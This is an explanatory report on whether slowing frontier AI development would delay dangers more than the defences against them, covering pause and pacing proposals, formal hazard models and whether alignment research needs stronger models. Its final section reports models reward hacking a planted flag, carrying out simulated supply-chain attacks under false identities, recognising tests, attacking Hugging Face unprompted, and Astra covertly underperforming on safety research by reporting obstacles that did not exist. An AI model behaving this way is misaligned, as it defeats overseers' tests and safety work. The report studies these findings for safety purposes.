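# Would slowing frontier AI delay its dangers more than the defences against them?

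## What would a slowdown slow, and what would count as a differential delay?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given date, together with the work of building them. A few companies do most of that work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and several Chinese laboratories that follow some months behind. Since 2023, and much more insistently since the summer of 2026, researchers, politicians and the heads of some of these companies have proposed slowing this work down. They expect coming models to be dangerous in ways the world cannot yet handle, and they want time to prepare. The main objection is that a slowdown would also delay the preparation, because the people doing it use AI too and may need better AI than they have.

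A company trains a model by running software on a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts text, writes code or completes tasks well. The chips and the hours of their use are called compute. More compute has been one of the main ways to make models more capable, but better methods are another. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares limiting compute to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Her example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose early 2025 model rivalled the best American ones while reportedly using a fraction of the compute. Capability research, meaning work that makes models more capable, therefore includes both the large training runs and the many smaller experiments behind them.

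Protective work here means safety research, cyber defence and biological countermeasures. Safety research is work that makes models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internals what it is computing), testing and monitoring. Cyber defence includes repairing software before attackers can break into it. Biological countermeasures include vaccines, sensors and treatments against engineered diseases.

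### Four things people call a slowdown

A pause is a temporary halt to capability research or a stated part of it. How much is halted matters a great deal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) speaks for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to pause AI research and development itself. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI stopped only its biggest training run, for a few weeks in 2026, while it tightened security and ran more tests.

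Pacing means running capability research below its maximum speed without halting it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts the methods into input limits, which restrict resources such as compute; safety gates, which a company must clear before it develops further; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. The distinction between pacing and a pause is not always clear, since a company that needs two years to clear a gate has in effect paused for two years.

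Delaying a model's public release does not slow its development. The company trains the model on schedule, tests it for longer and releases it later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes this from pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. During the delay, the company's staff can use the model, including to build its successor, while outsiders, both attackers and defenders, have to wait.

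Restricted access limits who can use a model or which of its capabilities they can use. It can be combined with a release delay. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found its capabilities similar to those that had already led to restrictions on Anthropic's models.

A pause and pacing slow development, while a release delay and restricted access slow only use. People on both sides mix up the two kinds of measure. Leicht complains that as long as no one knows what pacing would mean, its opponents will accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't, and its supporters will claim benefits it wouldn't bring.

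Under most proposals the models that people already have stay where they are. If companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, Rodriguez points out, people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do today, and researchers could keep studying them. A security team or a vaccine group would lose the model that would have come next, which may matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much of the current one they have put to use. (Access restrictions are the exception. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, according to Fortune, and in those weeks defenders lost a tool they already had.)

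### Differential technological development

The idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than their speed is older than any of these models. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that it is probably impossible to prevent a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. He thought people could still influence the rate at which various technologies develop, and perhaps their sequence. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which he defined as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially beneficial ones that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons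 for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it meant having defences in place before many independent powers could attack.

Bostrom added that developments which advance offence and defence equally are neutral from a security perspective, unless countries "we identify as responsible" carry them out. He also listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to hasten. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would shorten the vulnerable period between the first dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences against it. The main objection to an AI slowdown therefore dates from the same time as the concept that people now use to argue for one.

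In Bostrom's biological examples, the defence can be developed separately from the danger, since a government can fund a vaccine without funding a weapon. A general AI model does not allow this separation, because the same skill at finding flaws in a program helps both those who repair it and those who attack it. Slowing the frontier therefore delays both defence and attack, and it is unclear which it delays more.

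Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and a later version of the idea, from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, emphasises the speeding up. Buterin's November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) reported was a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, argued that delaying technology in general is very harmful, but that AI differs enough from other technology to deserve unusual care. He called his programme d/acc, short for "d" acceleration, and in a passage that CryptoSlate quoted, he said the "d" could stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Because d/acc is mainly about speeding up protective technology, someone can accept all of it and still be undecided about a slowdown.

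### The test, and why the calendar does not settle it

A slowdown produces a differential delay when it delays dangerous capabilities more than it delays the protection against them. This can be checked for one capability at a time by comparing the protection in place when the capability arrives under a slowdown with the protection that would have been in place when it arrived without one. If there is more protection under the slowdown, the delay is differential for that capability. A capability arrives when it first appears anywhere, whether at a company that slowed down, at a rival that did not, or in a model that anyone can download.

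An invented case shows how this differs from delay in months. Suppose a hundred water utilities run the same flawed control software, and the danger is a model that can break into it unaided. Without a slowdown, that model arrives in month 12. A slowdown delays it at the frontier companies until month 18.

Suppose first that engineers fix the software by hand, at five utilities a month. The slowdown works in this case, because they have fixed the software at 90 utilities when the danger arrives, instead of 60.

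The example becomes Bostrom's neutral case if one assumption changes and the repairs need an AI tool, which a weaker model makes possible in month 6 and which fixes ten utilities a month. Without the slowdown, 60 utilities are again safe when the danger arrives in month 12. The slowdown delays both the weaker model and the danger by six months, so repairs begin in month 12, the danger arrives in month 18, and the number of safe utilities is still 60. The six-month delay is worth having for its own sake, but it adds no protection.

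If a developer outside the slowdown reaches the dangerous capability in month 13 and shares nothing with the utilities, the repair tool will have been in use for one month by then. Ten utilities will be safe, compared with 60 without the slowdown.

In every version, the frontier companies hold back for six months. The number of utilities protected when the danger arrives rises by 30, stays the same, or falls by 50, depending on what the repairs need and who else is building AI.

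*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) also reasons by stages of capability rather than dates. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, from capability restraint, the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. He argues that safety progress takes time, and that at each stage people need enough time to make sure the next stage's AIs won't destroy humanity. He thinks this remains true even if AIs do most or all of the alignment research, because it still matters how long they have. That seems right, but it assumes that the AIs available during the wait are good enough to use the time, and the utilities in the second version had no such AIs for a year.

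Applying the test to real dangers is harder than counting utilities. A slowdown can pass it for one capability and fail it for another. For alignment, there is also no agreed way to measure "protection", and safety tests may be becoming less reliable. Rodriguez reports that when researchers ran safety tests on Astra, OpenAI's model of 2026, it could tell around half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in those tests is weak evidence that it is safe.

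### From an open letter to draft legislation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. The institute later called for a moratorium on superintelligence in a letter that, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, gathered over 50,000 signatures.

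In 2026 employees of the leading AI companies joined the calls for a way to slow AI, publishing a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. As Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this is a request to prepare for coordination later, not to change speed now. The request was cautious because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains, the companies increasingly agreed that a slowdown might become necessary, but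 none was in a position to slow down alone.

Amodei (2026) went further that September and called outright for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that the 2023 proposal had made little sense at the time because models were then too weak to show researchers much about future dangers.

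Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, but the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, did not. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* quotes President Trump saying that the United States leads China in AI and that he wants to keep it that way, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemning "fearmongering".

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation that would, among other things, require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. In a post that Common Dreams reproduced in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

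### Who wants what

The AI Futures Project wants a long pause. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China's leadership seemed set on racing to superintelligence regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on the dangers of superintelligence, also wants an international halt. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

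Amodei supports pacing but opposes a pause. In the November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the worry about authoritarian states as an objection to a unilateral pause, and wants Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how much time is needed to reduce the risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if used well, could greatly reduce it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small takes many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

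Leicht also rejects a pause, which he considers a blunder that would end with AI progress resuming from a worse position. He does support pacing, for a reason that has little to do with alignment. He worries that cyber defenders will be "still reeling from Mythos", Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities, when a freely downloadable equivalent comes out. He argues that slower progress would let them keep up and might spare the industry harsher intervention later.

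Those who oppose both do so for different reasons. Trump's reason is the race with China. The technology investor David Sacks objects that established companies can afford auditors and lawyers but new competitors cannot, so rules meant to restrain large companies end up protecting them. El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA*, a September 2026 column in a Colombian newspaper, repeats Sacks's point, then argues that safety itself may depend on advancing, which bears on differential delay. The columnist reasons that an AI that can exploit a software flaw can also find it before an attacker does, and that a model that understands biology better may raise some risks while helping people detect threats and develop treatments, so less capability does not automatically mean less risk. That is true, but by Bostrom's reckoning a model that helps both sides equally is only neutral, and the columnist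 gives no reason to think that delaying the next model would hurt defenders more than attackers.

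## When does slower development yield more protection at each level of danger?

Suppose protective work depends entirely on AI, so that a month of it achieves almost nothing with a weak model and a great deal with a strong one. A slowdown delays the strong models, so there may well be less protection on a given date than at full speed. But it also delays the dangerous models, and there may be more protection when they arrive because people will have had longer to use each generation of models.

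### Yield divided by speed

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability is an index, F, that runs from 0 to 1. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later AI model less dangerous. The amount it adds each month is the safety yield. The yield can depend on F, so safety research can improve as AI does. The yield also rises with the share of compute that goes to safety, but we assume for now that this share is fixed.

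Write σ(F) for the yield at capability F, in knowledge per month, and v for the speed of development, in capability per month. Over a short time, knowledge grows by σ(F) multiplied by that time, and capability grows by v multiplied by the same time. Dividing one by the other gives the knowledge gained per unit of capability:

dS/dF = σ(F) / v

If v halves, the company spends twice as long at each level of capability, so it has gained twice as much knowledge by the time it reaches any given level. This holds even if the yield depends wholly on AI, because a slow company and a fast one at the same F have the same models and therefore the same yield.

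How much protection a delay adds depends on when it happens. In the version of the water utilities example where repairs needed an AI tool, all six months of delay came before the tool existed, so they added no protection. If the same six months had come after the tool, engineers would have had it for twelve months instead of six and could have fixed all hundred utilities before the danger arrived. Half speed throughout would also have given them twelve months, with the tool arriving in month 12 and the danger in month 24.

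By this formula, a slowdown adds protection at a given level of danger only if it cuts the speed by a larger proportion than it cuts the yield. A power shortage that halved both capability research and safety research, for example, would halve both σ and v, leaving their ratio unchanged.

### An example with invented numbers

In a simple example, a danger appears when models reach the top of some range of capability. At full speed, developers cross the range in 12 months, spending six months in each half. Protective work adds 2 points of protection a month using models from the lower half and 6 points a month using models from the upper half. When the danger appears, protection stands at (6 × 2) + (6 × 6) = 48 points.

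At half speed, each half of development takes 12 months, and protection reaches 12 × 2 + 12 × 6 = 96. The company could instead develop at full speed but pause for 12 months. If it pauses at the start, it has only weak models to work with, so the pause adds 24 points and the total is 72. If it pauses just after the midpoint, when it has the better models, the pause adds 72 points and the total is 120.

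| Path | Danger arrives at the frontier | Protection at that point | Protection in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Month 12 | 48 | 48 |
| Half speed | Month 24 | 96 | 24 |
| 12-month pause at the start | Month 24 | 72 | 24 |
| 12-month pause at the midpoint | Month 24 | 120 | 48 |

All three slowdowns delay the danger by a year, and all three, including the pause that uses the weakest models, provide more protection when it arrives than full-speed development does. But the pause at the midpoint adds three times as much protection as the pause at the start, because the yield is three times as high at the midpoint.

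### When the doubling fails

The last column of the table matters if a rival ignores the slowdown and reaches the dangerous capability in month 12. Assume that nobody doing protective work can use the rival's models. At half speed the frontier company has only just reached the midpoint, so protection is 24, half of what full speed would have given. The pause at the start also leaves 24. The pause at the midpoint leaves 48, the same as full speed, because on both paths people have had the better models since month 6. (This relies on the yield staying flat across the upper half. If it kept climbing, the company that stopped would fall behind.)

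The further behind a rival is, the less it reduces the benefit of slowing down. Half speed reaches 48 points in month 16, so it adds protection against a rival more than four months behind the original schedule. The pause at the start doesn't reach 48 points until month 20, so the rival would have to be more than eight months behind. The same slowdown can therefore be a good idea with an eight-month lead and a bad one with a three-month lead.

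The doubling would also fail if learning came with each new model instead of each month. Researchers might learn most of what they can from a model in the first few weeks and then run out of things to try. If they learned 12 points from the lower-half models and 36 from the upper-half models, however long they had them, protection would be 48 on every path when the frontier reached the danger, so speed would make no difference.

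Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes something in between. He expects moderate progress in safety research before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, though he declines to define it), because researchers have to study its precursors and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work, so he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year. After that, the easy problems run out, and progress drops back to roughly its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow.

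Those stages are assumptions that he argues for but doesn't measure. If they are roughly right, and something similar happens with each weaker model along the way, doubling the time people have with a model would less than double what they learn from it. A slowdown would still help where developers now move on before the productive first months are over.

Knowledge can also go out of date. Suppose half of what people know at the midpoint doesn't apply to the upper-half models. Full speed then gives 42 points instead of 48, and half speed gives 84 instead of 96, so half speed still gives twice as much protection. The pause at the start loses more, falling from 72 points to 54. Its advantage over full speed shrinks from 24 points to 12, because half of what people learned during the pause no longer applies. If nothing learned on earlier models applies to the dangerous one, protection when that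 model arrives is zero at any speed. Only work on the dangerous model itself would then help, and developers would have to hold it back from wider use while they did that work.

### Danger that grows with time and danger that grows with progress

So far this report has treated the danger as one capability that arrives on a particular date. Gan's paper instead assumes a risk of catastrophe in every month, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk, called state hazard, comes from models that already exist. It accrues with time, because each month gives a model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The rest, called step hazard, comes from training a stronger model, since nobody can be sure beforehand how it will behave. It accrues with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. The paper compares the two hazards to the dangers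 of a mountain, where a climber faces thin air on each day spent high up and the risk of a fall on each stretch climbed.

The distinction comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In symbols, the hazard in a given month is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and v is again the speed. The factor e^(−S) is the protection. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard from both sources.

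Halving the speed of development doubles the months spent at each level, which doubles the state hazard that accrues there before protection is counted. The total step hazard before protection doesn't change. Halving the speed also doubles S, the safety knowledge available at each level, which lowers both hazards. Step hazard therefore always falls, as long as safety research achieves anything at all. State hazard at a level is proportional to e^(−S) at full speed and 2 × e^(−2S) at half speed, where S is the full-speed value in both cases. It falls only when S is above 0.69, which means that safety research at full speed would already have more than halved the danger at that level.

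If safety research achieves nothing, going slower only prolongs our exposure to dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, a rule that cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), gives a case where slowing adds risk even though safety research works. Suppose there is no step hazard, state hazard is the same for weak and strong models, and knowledge grows at a constant monthly rate. The hazard on any date is then the same whatever the company's speed, so a slower company is exposed for longer. The case is artificial, since the reason to worry about frontier models is that stronger ones are more dangerous. The result also requires the danger to end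 when the company reaches the top of the range.

Both papers make that last assumption in their main scenario, because a very capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. The assumption makes finishing quickly look better. With the fitted safety yield, when Gan lets state hazard continue after the end, the benefit of the rule that limits capability research rises from 58.6 to 64.3 percentage points, because knowledge gained late keeps protecting people. The benefit of another rule, which makes capability research use older models, rises much more, from 6.8 points to 29.8.

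Another forerunner of this accounting of time and progress is a small model that Damon Binder published in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the model compares the background risk of waiting with the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. If a system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and another year of work would raise that to 84 percent, the proportional improvement is 5 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if everything else that might destroy humanity has less than about a 5 percent chance of doing so that year. In Binder's model the danger of waiting comes from threats such as nuclear war, from which an aligned superintelligence would protect people, whereas in Gan's it comes from the AI models already in use.

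Bostrom also summarises a 2020 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. If so, faster growth could improve the chance of long-run survival by shortening this period, even if it raised near-term risk. Bostrom himself made a similar argument in 2002 for having superintelligence early. A later working paper by Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner, *Existential Risk and Growth*, separates the risk that accrues with time from the risk that accrues with progress. Gan uses this distinction to work out what slowing does when safety research is useless.

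Gan also draws on a warning from Trammell and Aschenbrenner. The formula makes monthly step hazard proportional to speed, so going slower leaves the total unchanged. If the hazard rises faster than speed, for instance because rushed teams skip checks, slowing down reduces the total step hazard as well. If monthly step hazard were proportional to the square of the speed, half speed would halve the total even if nobody learned anything. The assumption of proportionality therefore counts against slowdowns, and it isn't obviously right.

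### What a month of waiting is worth

A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Gan calculates the value of a short pause, assuming that the company afterwards follows the path it would have followed anyway, as

value of a month = knowledge added × hazard still ahead − hazard of waiting

Knowledge gained during the pause reduces all the hazard the company has yet to face, from both sources, so a month of learning can remove much more hazard than a month of exposure adds.

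In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, 18 months separate an AI that fully automates software engineering from one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group puts the probability of catastrophe over those months at 75 percent if development runs at full speed, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk.

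These percentages are the group's judgements, which Gan uses as inputs. Gan treats the capped system as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start with no growth in compute, then chooses the safety yield that makes such a pause lower the risk from 75 percent to 40. That yield is 0.086 a month, which means that a month of safety research reduces every later hazard by 8.3 percent. The model is therefore not evidence that a year's pause nearly halves the risk, because Gan chose the yield to produce that reduction.

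Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a 2022 estimate from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the danger is lower, a pause can reduce it by less in absolute terms, but the best time to pause stays the same because the hazard ahead and the hazard of waiting shrink together.

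A 75 percent probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386 over the whole period. (Monthly hazards add up, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H).) At the start, holding the first model costs only 0.002 a month, so the value of a month is

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

That is about a twelfth of the total hazard, or roughly 3 percentage points off the probability of catastrophe. The downside of waiting hardly matters at this stage. With these inputs, safety research would have to be about fifty times less productive before a pause at the start stopped being worthwhile, and if the first model were ten times as dangerous, the value would still be about 0.096.

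Later the calculation changes, because capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast. The company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, and three quarters of the hazard falls there. From month 15.9 the value of a month's delay is negative. By Gan's formulas, about 0.93 of the hazard is still ahead at that point, so a month of learning removes about 0.08, but holding the current model for a month now adds about 0.08 as well.

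The use people make of a pause moves these figures. If the company switches its capability-research compute to safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast, a month at the start is worth 0.255, and pausing pays until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual rate, and pausing stops paying at month 14.8. (Which of a company's activities should give up the compute is a separate problem.)

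### Whether to pause early or late

In the invented example, the yield tripled halfway through, and pausing at the midpoint was clearly best. Gan tests the same choice with hazard included, using a 12-month pause that moves capability-research compute to safety. The yield either stays constant or triples smoothly across the capability range. Either all knowledge carries over to stronger models, or only half of it does by the end of the range.

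| Safety yield over the range | Knowledge that carries over | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk from the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Every row starts from the 75 percent input. A later pause becomes clearly better only when the yield triples and much of the early knowledge would also have gone out of date. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause leaves a 27 percent risk of catastrophe, against 30 percent for a pause at the start. Tripling the yield alone does not make a later pause better, because waiting leaves earlier steps unprotected and means holding a more dangerous model for a year. The invented example left out these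 drawbacks because it counted only the protection in place at the end. Capability also rises so slowly at first that waiting a few months adds little yield.

Those 3 points are small compared with the roughly 45 gained by pausing at all, and they depend on the 18-month schedule. When Gan stretches the schedule to 36 months, the best start in that case moves to month 26.1, and the advantage over pausing at once grows to about 6 points. If half the knowledge is lost and the yield doesn't rise, the longer schedule moves the best start from month 2.1 to month 21.3, but the gain is only about 1 point. If all the knowledge carries over, pausing at once is best on both schedules.

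Bostrom argues more strongly for a late pause, in many cases after faster development, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is partly because he expects a burst of safety progress once AGI exists. If the total delay is limited, it makes sense to use it when it yields the most protection, as the midpoint pause did.

The best length for a pause depends on its goal as well as on how much protection it yields. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what would give people alive today the longest and best lives. In his simplest calculation, a successful superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so launching it beats never launching it as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. By that standard, each year of delay is a huge loss, because about 170,000 people die every day, and the best pause after AGI arrives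 often lasts only months or a few years. Someone who wanted to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible would accept much longer pauses. Bostrom left the analysis for that aim to future work, and in a note at the head of the paper's online post he recommends not fixating too much on the specific numbers.

He also gives a political reason not to pause too soon. People may conclude that an early pause was pointless and be less willing to accept another when it would help. Gan's figures don't account for this, because in that model the company follows the rule. They also give little support for pausing at the last possible moment, because the danger rises so quickly in the final months.

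Developers also don't have to fix the length of a pause in advance. In one version of Bostrom's model, they test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another 20 percent, and its chance of failing the test equals the remaining risk. They launch early if it keeps passing and keep working if it keeps failing. This works better than a fixed launch date, even though the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The tests would be less reliable still if the system recognised them, as Astra often did.

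### How productive safety research has to be

Lowering the total risk is a weaker promise than keeping risk below a limit at all times. The AI Futures Project has proposed such a limit, for example 1 percent per company per month. Supporters of the limit also need the slowdown to be short enough that no rival overtakes the leader, and the group estimates that a rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for a government to promise both the risk limit and a short enough slowdown.

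The scenario's ceiling on the combined hazard from three companies is 0.0492 a month. With no safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. At the fitted yield, and with every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2. The scenario allows 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay, so if safety research yields less than 0.57 times the fitted value, no schedule keeps both promises.

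Gan also finds a schedule that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the original development path a year late. Because its stock of chips has kept growing, development takes a smaller share of its compute, and the rest goes to safety. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at the lowest productivity that works and 2 percent at the fitted value. Customers would get nothing for two and a half years, and it is hard to imagine any company or government accepting that. If safety research is as productive as the fitted value, the company could keep both promises with 7.5 months of learning and still give customers some service during development, with an 8 percent risk of catastrophe.

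The schedule depends heavily on early knowledge staying useful. If only half of that knowledge remains useful across the capability range, the required productivity rises from 0.69 to 1.07 times the fitted value.

A government could instead set rules for how companies use their compute, without trying to measure the risk. It would know in advance how long the delay would be, but not how much safety it would gain. Gan tests several such rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, each time starting from a 75 percent risk and allowing a year's delay. Requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research cuts the risk by 15 to 71 percentage points. A pause that moves research compute to safety cuts it by 21 to 68 points. Requiring capability research to use older models has effects ranging from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise, because most of the delay comes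 late, when the models in use are already dangerous.

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Amodei has argued that today's models make the research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism but says it is "not a number a regulator can rely on". If the research keeps getting more productive as models improve, the case for pausing now rather than later depends on how much of what researchers learn from today's models will still apply to stronger ones.

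## Does alignment research need stronger models to study?

Much of alignment research consists of experiments on models. Researchers put a model in a situation where it could cheat or deceive, watch what it does, change its training and try again. If the failures that matter appear only in strong models, researchers will learn little from a month of studying a weak one, however many of them work on it.

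Amodei relies on this reasoning when he dismisses the pause proposed in 2023 but supports pacing now. He writes that the question then was what anyone would do with the extra time. Models could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception, cheating or hacking, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the extra time on alignment, interpretability, more testing and "operational excellence", which presumably means making fewer mistakes in everyday model building.

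Amodei doesn't say that the safety yield will keep rising, and his argument doesn't depend on that. If there really is almost no limit to what researchers can learn from current models, they can manage without stronger ones for a while.

In his essay *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, then head of a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote that the company's safety work depended "in large part on our access to frontier technology". He ranked staying close to the frontier as perhaps its top priority, within the limits of its safety rules. He explained that safety research involved some speculation because researchers usually couldn't yet experiment on the systems that would pose the risks. He expected that once AI could replace people in most remote work, including AI research, they could study models much closer to the ones they ultimately had to align.

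Bowman's first point is about one company's position relative to the others. A laboratory that falls two generations behind has to study outdated models while its rivals build ones it can't examine. If all the leading companies slowed down together, Anthropic would still be at the frontier and have the best models to study. This point therefore counts much more against Anthropic slowing alone than against a slowdown that binds everyone. His other point, that later models resemble the dangerous ones more closely, applies to both kinds of slowdown.

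An older reply to such arguments is that alignment researchers have never run out of models to study. Theory, interpretability and testing methods all lag behind existing models, so researchers would still have plenty to do during a halt. Rodriguez comes close to this argument when she says that safety tests aren't yet good enough to show whether today's models are safe.

### Failures that only capable models showed

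One common failure is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives an example from a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called the flag. For some of the hardest exercises, OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding test software, which the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, made a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting.

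Reaching the planted flag took about as much skill as the easier exercises in the set. A model from 2023 would almost certainly have failed to reach it, so researchers would have learned nothing about whether it would cheat if it could. OpenAI designed the test only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an incident that arose from difficult ExploitGym problems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked for similar behaviour in several models. In its test, a model works on a hard security exercise after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. Other AI models simulate everything it does online, so it can't harm anyone. AISI counted how often each model carried out a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people's programs rely on. Financial Express' *AI can explain how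 it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra did this in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller scale, in none. In some runs Astra invented false identities and dealt with simulated developers to get its code accepted.

A model also has to be fairly capable before it can tell a test from real work, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the Anthropic model, released in September 2025, said it was being tested or refused to continue about 13 percent of the time, much more than earlier models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, later found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the rate was 50.6 percent.

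OpenAI's researchers found another failure by accident while using Astra for safety research. The model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes their account of a follow-up experiment with matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items when the researchers described the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when they described it as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such gap. The researchers had no evidence that Astra was doing this strategically. One of them, Marcus Williams, thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing them openly.

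This last case suggests that researchers cannot prepare for stronger models entirely in advance. AISI and others had worried for some time that a model might sabotage safety research. AISI tested Astra for this before its release and found no instances, but the test missed the form the danger took.

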